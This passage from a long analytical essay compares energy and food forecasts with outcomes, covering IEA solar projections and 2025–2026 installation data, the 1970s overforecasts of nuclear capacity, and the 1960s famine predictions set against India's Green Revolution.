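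The most likely explanation for those forecasts is that the policy rule lowered the long-run scenarios, pessimistic cost assumptions lowered both series, and methods suited to slow-moving fuels produced the flat shape. Loyalty to oil and coal cannot explain them. A subtler influence on the IEA, through its choice of staff or questions, is possible but very hard to test. It is still unclear why the agency, which saw the same error year after year, corrected the starting point of its forecasts but not the slope.

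### The case for near-linear growth

One day additions will stop growing, and a forecaster who draws a flat line every year will then be right. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, with slow beginnings, rapid growth and then a levelling off. The standard formula is the logistic function:

capacity = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the year in which annual additions peak. Early data provide almost no information about L. For example, two curves with k at 0.3 might have ceilings of 100 and 1,000, with annual additions peaking in year 20 for the first and between years 27 and 28 for the second. In year 10 they are at 4.7 and 5.0, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. By year 20 they have reached 50 and 91, and the second eventually becomes ten times as large as the first.

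The best evidence for long periods of steady growth comes from *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, Nature Energy, 2026), which examines wind and solar power country by country. In many countries, annual additions rose, peaked and then fell, which on a logistic curve would mean that growth was starting to level off. In quite a few of them, a change of policy then set off another burst of building. Over several such bursts, total growth was close to linear, with the share of electricity from solar or wind rising by roughly the same amount each year.

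To turn this into a world forecast, they simulated 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries that adopted the technology at different times and whose growth came in one or two pulses. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each world's outcome from the early part of its countries' histories, then applied it to the real data. In a backtest using data up to 2015, the method projected that solar would supply 4.8% of the world's electricity in 2023 and onshore wind 7.8%. Both projections were close; wind supplied 7%. The method also did better than simple exponential or logistic curves for five technologies, including nuclear power and mobile phones.

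Their central projection is that solar will supply 12.3% of electricity in 2030 and 21% in 2050, with a 50% chance that the 2030 figure falls between 10.6% and 14.8%. This forecast is quite low. Solar generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, over 8% of all electricity and 600 more than the year before. If it kept adding 600 a year and total electricity use grew by 3% a year, its share in 2030 would be 14% to 15%. For the central projection to be right, annual additions would soon have to fall well below 600 terawatt-hours.

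Their results do not vindicate the IEA's old projections, because steady growth appears in countries where solar has already accelerated, and they estimate that solar took off worldwide only in about 2010. By 2023 it had taken off in 90 countries, many of them recently, and they find no sign yet that worldwide growth has passed its peak. The IEA was projecting constant annual installations when most of these countries had hardly begun. The case for near-linear growth is stronger now than in 2010, and will probably get stronger as fewer large countries remain to start.

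### The 2025 record and two ways of counting it

Two figures for solar additions in 2025 are widely quoted: 605 GW from the IEA and 664 GW from SolarPower Europe, the European industry association, as pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports. Each is a record and about 12% higher than the same organisation's figure for 2024. Comparing SolarPower Europe's figure for 2024, 595 GW, with the IEA's for 2025 would wrongly suggest that growth had almost stopped.

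Published figures differ partly because solar capacity can be measured in direct current (DC), which panels produce, or in alternating current (AC), which the grid uses. An inverter converts DC to AC and often has a lower rating than the panels, so a plant with 120 megawatts of panels and a 100-megawatt inverter can be recorded at either size. China's official figure for 2025 was 315 GW in AC terms, according to TaiyangNews' *Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time*, whereas the IEA gives nearly 370 GW and SolarPower Europe 382 GW. REN21 considers that the world total for 2023 could have been as high as 446 GW instead of 407 GW, depending on how the Chinese figures are converted.

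But China accounts for only about 12 GW of the 59 GW difference between the two world totals, and the IEA's figures for India and the European Union are a little higher. Most of the difference must come from other countries, many of which have poor statistics, so each organisation has to make its own conversions and its own estimate of unregistered panels.

### The fall expected in 2026

SolarPower Europe expects solar additions to fall in 2026 for the first time in more than twenty years. Its middle scenario is 612 GW, 8% below its own count for 2025, and its low scenario is a 25% fall. pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the research company BloombergNEF forecast a decline, and that by June 2026 it expected 640 GW on its own count. In November, Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026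 for first time* (2026) carried a similar forecast from the analysts GlobalData, with a recovery from 2027. GlobalData describes this as the first fall since 2018, so on its figures additions have fallen before.

The main cause is China, where SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 24%. In June 2025 the Chinese government replaced fixed long-term prices for new solar power with competitive auctions. Developers hurried to finish projects before the change, then slowed down. This made installations unusually high in 2025 and low in 2026, and SolarPower Europe warns against interpreting the decline as a structural slowdown.

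The figures so far in 2026 show the same trend, with exceptions. BloombergNEF's figures, presented in June, showed installations in China well below the previous year's. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *PV module imports to Brazil drop by 48% in H1 2026*, reports that Brazil's panel imports in the first half of the year fell from 10.6 GW to 5.5 GW. But Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia sharply increased their purchases of Chinese panels between March and May, during the disruption that followed the war in the Middle East.

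Another, more lasting obstacle is that solar plants in one region all produce at the same time of day, so each new one lowers the price the others receive. In the first quarter of 2026, Spain had 397 hours of negative electricity prices, equal to more than a third of the quarter's daytime hours. When prices are that low, plants may have to switch off, which makes cheaper panels less attractive. This is one answer to Koomey's question about why sales might stop growing while costs fall, and it is a much stronger one in 2026 than it was when solar supplied 2% of electricity. Batteries can move some output to the evening, but those that BloombergNEF expects in 2026 could store only about 43 minutes of peak output from the year's new panels.

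Jenny Chase, BloombergNEF's lead solar analyst, expects the world to install more solar than her company's economic model projects, because solar and batteries have usually beaten forecasts. Raising forecasts to correct for past errors would have improved nearly every solar forecast of the past twenty years, but it would fail when growth slowed.

The agency's critics could make the same mistake. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect annual additions to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030 and possibly 3,000 GW during the 2030s. De l'Epine (2026), who runs the market survey of an IEA research programme on solar power, thinks additions cannot reach even 1,000 GW until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. SolarPower Europe has cut its forecast of total capacity in 2030 from 7,100 GW to 6,600 GW.

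### The renewables report of November 2026 and the uncounted panels

The IEA's latest five-year report, published in November 2026, forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, almost exactly the 2025 level. The previous edition also forecast about 3,600 GW, for 2025 to 2030, with annual additions rising slowly from around 600 GW to 700 GW.

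This forecast would be another nearly flat line on Hoekstra's chart. This time other forecasters also expect a fall in 2026, but they are more optimistic about the years after it. SolarPower Europe's forecast for 2030 implies additions of more than 700 GW a year, and its counting method, which gives higher figures, explains only part of the difference from the IEA. If the IEA is right, it will have made the same forecast for about twenty years before it came true, which would be little evidence that it can time the change.

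Comparing forecasts with outcomes also requires a reliable count of installations. The IEA devoted its 16 November newsletter, *Energy Snapshot* (2026), to the gap between the solar panels many developing countries import from China and the far smaller amount they report installing. Africa's imports reached 26 GW in 2025, while reported installations were about 10 GW, according to EconoTimes' *Africa's Solar Imports Outpace Official Additions as Distributed Power Expands* (2026).

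EcoPortal's *La AIE detecta una brecha masiva entre la importación de paneles solares* (2026) reports the agency's explanation for why countries import more solar panels than they record as installed. Households and businesses with unreliable electricity, or none, buy panels and install them without connecting to a grid, so governments cannot easily record them. Traders also re-export some of the panels to avoid tariffs elsewhere. The IEA expects nearly 80 GW of off-grid solar between 2026 and 2031, two and a half times as much as between 2020 and 2025.

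The gap of 16 GW is very large for Africa, but it equals less than 3% of the IEA's world total, and re-exports explain some of it. Counting the missing panels would therefore make the agency's past forecasts look slightly worse without changing the pattern. The undercount matters more to anyone trying to spot the next break, since fast growth may begin where official figures are least likely to show it.

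### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The rule against assuming new policies became a political issue in 2025. Until 2020, the *World Energy Outlook* included a Current Policies Scenario, which counted only measures already in law. The agency then dropped it, saying such a future was "difficult to imagine" in the circumstances. The main scenario since then, the Stated Policies Scenario, also includes announced plans that the agency thinks governments are likely to carry out. It showed demand for oil, gas and coal peaking.

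The Trump administration objected to those peaks, and some Republicans said they discouraged investment in fossil fuels. The United States provides 14% of the IEA's budget, and in July 2025 its energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to withdraw the country unless the agency changed. In November the IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario, in which demand for oil and gas keeps rising until 2050. Evans and Nam (2025) note in *Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* that it was the first scenario the agency's report discussed in detail.

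Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called the scenario "entirely politically motivated". When reporters asked the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, whether Washington had pressed for it, he said the agency received "suggestions, critiques and pushes from everywhere", according to Thomet and Hours (2025), in *Renewables outpace fossil fuels despite US policy shift*. He said the agency had added scenarios because of political and economic uncertainty and differing views about the future of energy. Birol neither confirmed nor ruled out American influence, but critics have good reason to suspect it, given the threat and the size of the contribution.

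A scenario with frozen policies can still be useful, because it shows a government what would happen if it did nothing more. But it misleads readers who take it for the most likely future, as American critics of the agency did when they called "business as usual" the likely scenario. The IEA warned against this before publication, writing that for technologies already spreading fast, business as usual would mean "continuing the current process of change", and in some cases speeding it up. Koomey had made much the same objection to the agency's own solar projections years earlier.

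The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 again has a chapter on the Current Policies Scenario. The agency announced the edition as a response to an "unprecedented shock" to the energy system and said "its duration will determine the scale of the change".

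## Nuclear power: an expansion that was forecast and did not come

In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government body that both promoted and licensed nuclear power, forecast that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body for nuclear energy that is separate from the IEA, was about as far out for the world as a whole. Goodman and Krymm, in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, gave both organisations' figures:

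| Nuclear capacity in 2000 | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, AEC | 850 to 1,400 | 98 |
| World, AEC | 2,450 to 3,950 | about 350 |
| World, IAEA | 3,600 most likely, 5,300 maximum | about 350 |

Forecasters saw a good case for expecting nuclear stations to generate more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. That shift did not happen, but they had expected it largely because they did not foresee a break in the trend of electricity use.

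### Why a boom looked likely

Electricity use in industrial countries had been growing by 7% to 8% a year, which doubles it every nine or ten years. Forecasters expected this to continue until at least the end of the century. At that rate, a utility must build as much capacity in a decade as it already owns, so a new technology can grow very large without replacing any old power stations.

Nuclear power also looked cheap. After the price of oil quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Goodman and Krymm put the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour at no more than 0.4 cents from a reactor and 1.6 cents from an oil-fired station. The saving would repay a reactor's extra construction cost in three to four years. The AEC had also expected construction costs to fall.

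Reactor orders seemed to confirm all this. American utilities ordered 41 GW in 1972, 47 GW in 1973 and 33 GW in 1974, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). By the end of 1974 they had ordered 217 GW, net of cancellations, and had about 30 GW licensed and running.

The forecasters did more than extend the trend. World nuclear capacity had grown from 7 GW in 1965 to about 92 GW in 1975, or 29% a year, and reaching the IAEA's figure of 3,600 GW required only 16% a year after that. Goodman and Krymm reasoned that, on cost alone, nearly all large stations built after 1980 should be nuclear, then lowered their figures to allow for shortages of finance, engineering problems and public opposition. They also checked that their main forecast would hold if fossil fuel prices fell by a third, but it was still ten times too high.

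### Slower growth in demand

From 1966 to 1972, the regional councils that coordinate American utilities forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7% a year or more. After the 1973 oil embargo, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. By 1981, the councils were forecasting growth of between 1.8% and 4.2% a year for the next decade.

A slowdown like this affects power station construction much more than electricity use. American utilities had about 475 GW of capacity of all kinds at the end of 1974 (Lane, 1977, *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Electricity Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*). If no stations close, utilities must add 2,100 GW for capacity to grow by 7% a year for 25 years, but only about 520 GW, a quarter as much, for it to grow by 3% a year. At 3% growth, even if every new station had been nuclear, the country would have had around 550 GW of nuclear capacity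 in 2000, far below the AEC's lowest forecast.

Lower demand explains only part of the error. Reactors would have had to make up 39% of new capacity to reach 850 GW in the 7% case. The same share in the 3% case gives about 230 GW, more than twice the actual figure. This calculation is crude, since the AEC may have assumed slower growth in its low case, but it suggests that nuclear power also made up a much smaller share of new capacity than expected.

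Official planners in France also overestimated demand. Global Chance, a French group of energy experts, reports that in 1973 they expected the country to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. The state-owned utility, EDF, nevertheless kept all its reactor orders and ended up with too much capacity. When an organisation can carry out its own forecast, the forecast is partly a plan, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of the forecaster's judgement.

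### Rising costs and cancelled orders

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* compares what American utilities expected when they began building with what happened. Costs are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and leave out interest:

| Construction began | Cost expected at start | Final cost | Months expected at start | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
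| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |

Including financing, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Regulators changed safety rules during construction, and builders had to redo finished work, but the agency's analysts could not separate the effect of regulation from that of poor management with the data they had. They found that experience lowered costs for utilities that managed their own construction. At most plants, however, outside contractors were in charge, and those with more experience did not build more cheaply. Most of the industry therefore did not show the fall in cost with experience that Wright's law describes.

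Utilities ordered only four reactors in 1975 and placed their last orders of the period in 1978. Between 1972 and 1982 they cancelled 100 reactors totalling 110 GW, or 45% of everything they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. They cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the cancellations and trouble raising money for 44. Utilities had already cancelled 52 reactors by the end of 1978, before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that many people associate with the end of the boom.

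Official forecasts fell more slowly than reactor orders. In 1975 the AEC's successor cut the lowest forecast of American nuclear capacity in 2000 from 850 GW to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By 1979 orders had almost stopped, but GAO, which audits the government for Congress, used a figure of 340 GW that reflected official expectations before the accident. That was still more than three times the actual capacity in 2000.

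### Overestimates of energy demand

Nearly all American energy forecasters in the 1970s overestimated demand. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of forecasts from that decade with actual energy use in 2000, which was about 103 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. The last official forecast before the oil embargo, published in 1972, was 201 exajoules. It was based on the assumption that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. The revised forecast of 1975 accounted for higher prices but was still 172 exajoules.

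Better price forecasts would not have solved the problem. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, yet overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Their model relied on past relationships between prices, income and energy use and could not represent the new technology that higher prices would encourage.

The physicist Amory Lovins came closest, with a scenario meant to show that the country could manage with far less energy. But his scenario included no nuclear power, and it had energy use falling by the end of the century, when it was actually rising by 1.7% a year. A study from 1963 got energy use in 1980 about right because it underestimated growth before the embargo and overestimated it afterwards, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. The accuracy of these two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that their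 methods were good.

Craig and colleagues advise forecasters to publish their assumptions, to prefer models simple enough for outsiders to check, and to stop treating past human behaviour as a fixed law. They also recommend using several scenarios and choosing strategies that depend less on any forecast. This last advice would have helped utilities most, because a reactor begun in 1974 took eleven years to build and its owner had to guess demand in the mid-1980s. Smaller, quicker projects would have let the owner wait to see how demand developed.

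The advice is less helpful for judging how likely a break is. Craig and colleagues think that nobody could have predicted the 1973 oil shock with certainty, although planners at Shell had considered something like it. After the shock, some forecasters did predict slower growth in electricity demand. California's energy commission noticed in the 1970s that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly concluded that demand would grow more slowly.

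### Nuclear power in 1974 and solar power in 2010

Rapid growth could not have told a forecaster that nuclear power would stall and solar power would not, since both technologies grew rapidly. Dependence on government was not a much better guide. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the AEC paid for research, lent fuel to early reactors and owned the reactor at the first full-scale plant. Congress also limited the industry's liability for accidents. But solar power relied on subsidies too, so a forecaster who distrusted subsidised technologies would have been right about nuclear power but wrong about solar.

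A forecaster could reasonably have distrusted the AEC because it was promoting the technology whose growth it forecast. Multinational Monitor (1986) quotes Bupp, a Harvard business professor, who complained in 1978 of a "systematic confusion of expectation with fact" in the nuclear industry and a lack of independent work on actual costs. But promoters' forecasts can also be too low, as the European wind industry's were around 2000.

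The trend in costs was the best clue. By 2010, solar panels had been getting cheaper for more than thirty years. For nuclear plants, utilities' cost estimates at the start of construction doubled, after inflation, between 1966–67 and 1972–73. The plants begun in 1966–67 were being finished around 1974, at about twice their expected cost. A forecaster who extended each technology's cost record would have expected solar power to get cheaper and nuclear power to get more expensive.

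Forecasters had respectable reasons to discount that record in 1974. It was short, and high inflation obscured it. Coal-fired stations were also becoming much more expensive to build, so nuclear power seemed to be keeping its advantage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, an AEC study that year concluded that reactors could compete with coal even if their construction costs rose by another 40%. However, plants begun in 1974–75 ended up costing nearly four times their initial estimates.

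Forecasters could also see how large reactors were, but not why their size mattered. A 1,000-megawatt reactor has the capacity of four million 250-watt solar panels. Panel makers can repeat and adjust their work millions of times, but the world had only about 200 reactors in 1975. Reactors also took so long to build that American utilities had ordered seven times as much capacity as they were operating, and they placed those orders with little experience to learn from. Gambhir and colleagues cite research from 2020 which found that costs fall faster for technologies with smaller units.

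In 1974 most engineers expected larger nuclear plants to be cheaper per kilowatt. The Energy Information Administration's cost analysis later found that this was true only if construction time stayed the same, in which case a plant 25% larger cost 12% less per kilowatt. But the larger plant typically took 18% longer to build, and a delay of that length was associated with a 22% increase in cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

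A careful forecaster in 1974 could have justified a much wider range than the AEC's, though probably not a central case of 98 GW. Forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 had almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970 and then fallen by 30%, which was already a reason to doubt them. Lane found that forecasts of nuclear generation in 2000 varied by a factor of about thirty, too much to form a consensus, but he still chose a figure that gave nuclear power half of the country's generating capacity.

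### The problem of hindsight

The political scientist William Ascher objected to this kind of exercise in 1978, in a passage that Craig and colleagues quote. He wrote that researchers can show with hindsight which method would have suited a particular technology, but that this does not tell anyone which method to use now.

A test that separates two cases is very easy to find. Suppose a yes-or-no test has nothing to do with success, and each technology has an even chance of passing it. Nuclear and solar power will still get different results half the time, and someone can usually think of a reason why the difference should matter. With three independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one separates them is 7 in 8.

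This objection is weaker against the cost trend than against unit size, because researchers have tested the cost trend on about fifty other technologies. For nuclear power, though, the trend may depend on the country. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and shows a more varied history than the usual account of ever-rising costs.

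Nuclear forecasts since the 1970s have been both too high and too low. In 2000 the IEA projected that world capacity would fall to 323 GW by 2020, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. In 2007 the IAEA projected 447 to 679 GW for 2030, according to *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007). The lower figure included only reactors already under construction or firmly planned. Capacity was 370 GW in 2006 and 377 GW in 2024, so a forecast of no change, which was badly wrong for solar power, would have been very accurate for nuclear.

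The IAEA has become more optimistic again. Its high case in September 2025 was 992 GW by 2050, with 24% of the new capacity coming from small modular reactors, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections* (2025). Manufacturers hope to mass-produce these reactors in factories. They will be a fairer test of whether unit size matters, because forecasters can make their predictions before they know the result.

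## The famines forecast in the 1960s and the Green Revolution

Drought struck India in 1965 and 1966. The harvest of foodgrains (cereals and pulses) fell by a fifth and was no better the following year, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Index Numbers of Area, Production and Yield of Foodgrains*. The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that President Lyndon Johnson agreed to send 10 million tonnes of American wheat, almost as much as India harvested in 1966. He then slowed the shipments because India had condemned the bombing of North Vietnam.

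Two American bestsellers of those years forecast much worse. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the brothers William and Paul Paddock argued that populations in poor countries were exploding while farming there was static, that famine would be widespread by 1975, and that the United States would not have enough wheat to save everyone. They wanted the country to send food only where it could make a difference, and they judged India and Egypt beyond help. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that "in the 1970s hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". He could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980.

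Both books forecast a break in the trend. Ehrlich expected the world's death rate to rise substantially, but it fell from 13 per thousand people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in the late 1980s. India fed close to 200 million more people in 1981 than in 1965, though it fed many of them poorly.

Famines still happened. According to Econlib, an economics website, a list by the historian Cormac Ó Gráda has six famines that each killed more than a million people in the fifty years before Ehrlich's book, a base rate of about one a decade, and none that certainly killed that many afterwards. Bangladesh may have had one that large in 1974. Estimates of the deaths run from the government's 27,000 to 1.5 million, though the higher figure doesn't fit Ó Gráda's list. Even 1.5 million is less than 1% of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean.

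In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. But the total covers forty years instead of ten, and it presumably includes many deaths from the chronic undernourishment that existed before 1968. Such deaths would mark a break from the past only if their rate had risen.

### What the agencies projected

The US Department of Agriculture had a much calmer view. In *World Food Situation, Prospects for World Grain Production, Consumption, and Trade*, Abel (1967) and his colleague Anthony Rojko projected that in 1980, at recent prices, the world would be able to grow 30 to 63 million tonnes more grain than it used. If harvests in the poor importing countries grew only at the historical rate, those countries would need to import 54 to 58 million tonnes, twice as much as in 1964/65. Since the world had enough capacity to grow the food, they thought the difficulty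 was how poor countries would pay for it.

Their projections for India can be compared with official Indian cereal figures, although the definitions may differ slightly. The outcomes below are three-year averages because one good or bad monsoon can change a harvest by 15% or more.

| India's grain output (million tonnes) | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 82 | 100 |
| Trend plus the new farm programmes of the late 1960s | 87 | 106 |
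| Moderate improvement in the 1970s | | 115 |
| Rapid improvement in the 1970s | | 126 |
| Outcome | 93 | 114 |

Abel and Rojko's most likely figure for 1970, 87 million tonnes, was 6% too low. For 1980 they expected a figure between the extremes, and their moderate case was almost exactly right. They thought it "most unlikely" that poor countries as a group would reach the 4% annual growth in their rapid case, and India's growth was well below that rate.

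Other official work sounded more alarming, partly because it estimated what was needed rather than what was likely. Brown (1963), in *Man, Land & Food*, calculated that for poor countries to eat modestly better, they would have to, among other things, raise their fertiliser use from 5 million tonnes to 33 million by 1980. He wrote that the purpose of such models was "not necessarily to show what will happen".

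Cochrane, Mackie and Chappell, also writing in 1963, distinguished a nutritional deficit, meaning the food missing from people's diets, from an economic deficit. By the department's figures, the poor countries outside communist Asia would have needed about 25 million tonnes more grain around 1960 to give everyone the minimum calories. That gap was real, but people without money could not turn their need for food into demand, and a reader who confuses the two will expect a catastrophe in almost any year.

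Journalists sometimes made this kind of mistake. In 1979 the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) presented a report to its council that expressed fear that poor countries would be unable to afford their growing grain imports. According to Johnson's *World Food Situation*, the Associated Press reported this as "a massive food shortage" that could bring "economic disaster" within twenty years.

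### How short-stalked wheat raised yields

The Green Revolution was the spread of new wheat and rice varieties through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s, along with the fertiliser and water they needed. Traditional wheat has tall, thin stalks, and a lot of fertiliser makes the heads of grain so heavy that the stalks collapse.

Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist who began working in Mexico in 1944, first bred wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He then crossed it with a semi-dwarf variety that grew to half to two-thirds of the usual height and had stalks that could hold up a large head of grain. He grew two generations a year, at sites with different altitudes and day lengths, which also gave him plants that tolerated a wide range of conditions. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines did similar work on rice.

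India's government encouraged farmers to grow the new wheat by guaranteeing minimum prices, subsidising fertiliser and irrigation, lending them money, and setting up a state corporation to buy and store grain (The Breakthrough Institute, *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*).

The next table combines the Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* (2024), *Area Under Cultivation* (2023) and *Yield Per Hectare* (2018). For the first two years, output comes from The Wire, and area is calculated by dividing output by yield.

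| Crop year | Wheat area (million hectares) | Yield (kg per hectare) | Output (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | about 13 | 913 | about 12 |
| 1965–66 | about 12.6 | 827 | 10.4 |
| 1966–67 | 12.8 | 887 | 11.4 |
| 1967–68 | 15.0 | 1,103 | 16.5 |
| 1968–69 | 16.0 | 1,169 | 18.7 |
| 1969–70 | 16.6 | 1,208 | 20.1 |
| 1970–71 | 18.2 | 1,307 | 23.8 |
| 1971–72 | 19.1 | 1,380 | 26.4 |

Wheat output more than doubled in seven years, even counting from the last harvest before the drought. Higher yields account for about half of the increase and extra land for the other half. If yields had stayed at their 1964–65 level, the land under wheat in 1971–72 would have produced about 17 million tonnes, 9 million less than it did. The difference is about 9% of India's cereals that year and a little less than the shipment Johnson had promised.

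India's crop yields rose more slowly than popular accounts suggest. The Breakthrough Institute writes that while Ehrlich was appearing on American television, Indian farmers had worked out how to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. According to official figures, wheat yields rose 51% between 1964–65 and 1971–72, and rice yields rose only 6%. Wheat yields did not triple until the end of the 1990s.

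### What forecasters could have known in 1967

By 1967 the evidence for the new wheat was public and fairly strong. Mexico's wheat harvest in 1963 was six times that of 1943, and the country had become an exporter. Borlaug visited India in 1963, bringing seed from four promising strains for trials across the north. India had already decided to support farm prices when it imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966.

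At a typical sowing rate of around 100 kg per hectare, that seed would plant 180,000 hectares, or 1.4% of India's wheat land. Even at the poor average yield of 1966–67, those fields would produce enough seed for 1.6 million hectares, and the next harvest enough for 14 million, more than all the land then under wheat. Farmers would not have saved every grain for sowing, and fertiliser and water were much harder to supply, but anyone who did this calculation could see that a shortage of seed would not delay the change for long.

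Abel and Rojko knew about the programme and had added 5 million tonnes to India's 1970 figure to account for the new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation. They also cited a study of 26 developing countries, 12 of which had raised crop output by more than 4% a year between 1948 and 1963. These countries differed widely in climate, literacy and system of government. The Paddocks' assumption of static farming was therefore already wrong for much of the poor world when they made it.

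Pessimism about India was nevertheless respectable. In May 1967 a panel of the US President's Science Advisory Committee called the prospects for hungry countries "both sobering and alarming". It estimated that doubling their farm output by 1985 would cost $21 billion for fertiliser, seed, pesticides and machinery, not counting irrigation or research. Ehrlich wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. He removed the remark from his 1971 edition, but The Wire dates self-sufficiency in cereals to 1974. If that is right, the people he had met were correct about 1971. They could, however, have expected India to still need imports then without expecting mass starvation.

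### Thirty food projections and the effect of prices

The economists McCalla and Revoredo-Giha (2001), in *Prospects for global food security*, compared half a century of food forecasts with what happened. They counted at least 30 quantitative projections, mostly from FAO and the US Department of Agriculture. Both organisations consistently underestimated world production and consumption. Their projections were more accurate five to ten years ahead than fifteen to thirty, and mostly did not improve with practice.

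Projections for the whole world were also much more accurate than those for single regions, because regional errors offset each other, but governments mostly used these models to judge countries and regions. Suppose one region produces 60 million tonnes and another 40. A forecaster who is 25% too low for the first and 30% too high for the second predicts 45 and 52, for a total of 97. The world figure is only 3% too low, but a government that used the regional figures to plan food aid would send it to the wrong place.

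Even so, the models did better than the qualitative predictions of famine. McCalla and Revoredo-Giha found no major famine since the Second World War caused by a persistent shortfall in supply. They argue that extending a few worrying trends separately, such as population growth or the loss of farmland, leaves out how people respond. A model fitted to past data includes some of those responses even if its builder does not fully understand them.

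The most important response is to prices. Suppose that over some period, at unchanged prices, demand for grain would rise from 100 to 130 and supply from 100 to 120. A forecaster who holds prices constant announces a shortage of 10. Now let each 1% rise in price reduce demand by about 0.3% and increase supply by about 0.2%:

130 × p^(−0.3) = 120 × p^(0.2), so p = (130/120)² ≈ 1.17

When the price rises by 17%, farmers grow 124 and buyers buy 124, so the shortage disappears. The forecast should have been for somewhat higher grain prices.

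People can still go hungry. Buyers take 6 less than they would have at the old price, and most of the reduction probably falls on people who were already short of food. If supply and demand respond only weakly, by 0.1% each, the price must rise by 49%, which poor families may be unable to pay. Abel and Rojko thought both responses were probably weak. They held prices constant in their own calculation, but warned that the resulting surplus was "not likely to materialize" because prices, trade or government policy would adjust first.

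Over the long run, grain became cheaper. FAO describes a long decline in real food prices and concludes that demand had limited world output more than farmers' capacity to produce had, while hundreds of millions of people still did not have enough to eat. In *Longrun Changes in World Food Supply and Demand*, Hanrahan, Urban and Deaton (1984) found that developing countries' food production had grown steadily since 1950 and that prices had been fairly stable except in the 1970s. Anyone who judged the famine forecasts during the price spike of the mid-1970s could easily have thought them half right. Baldos and Hertel (2016) expected crop prices to resume a modest decline after a later spike.

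Trend models miss real breaks. FAO admits that it and others failed to foresee the collapse of farm production, demand and trade in the formerly communist countries.

### Whether the Green Revolution was a break

Glenn Davis Stone, an environmental scientist, argues in The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (2023) that the new seeds probably produced no more food than India would have grown anyway. He says India imported wheat in the 1960s because its government favoured heavy industry, accepted cheap American grain for its cities, and urged farmers to grow export crops such as jute. When the government began to pay more for wheat, farmers grew more of it and less of other crops. After the drought, total foodgrain output returned to its earlier growth rate. The fertiliser used per tonne of food rose from 8 kg in 1965 to 44 kg in 1980, and India had to import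 much of it.

Indiastat's *Yield Per Hectare Foodgrains in India* has yields from 1950, which allow a partial test. The table gives average annual growth in yield between three-year averages.

| Yield growth per year | 1950–53 to 1962–65 | 1962–65 to 1976–79 | 1976–79 to 1988–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Rice | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| All foodgrains | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

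Wheat yields show a clear break from their earlier trend. For foodgrains as a whole, Stone is right that yields grew no faster in the first years of the Green Revolution than before it, because growth in rice yields slowed as growth in wheat yields sped up. Overall foodgrain yields grew somewhat faster in the 1980s, when growth in rice yields recovered.

Total output is harder to judge, because the trend depends on the starting year. India's foodgrain output grew by 2.1% a year between the good harvests of 1958–59 and 1964–65, and by 2.6% a year from then until 1970–71. If the first period starts one year later, its growth rate is 3.0%, and growth appears to have slowed instead of accelerating. India's population was growing by 2.2% to 2.4% a year, so an increase in output growth too small to show up reliably in the data could decide whether food per person rose or fell.

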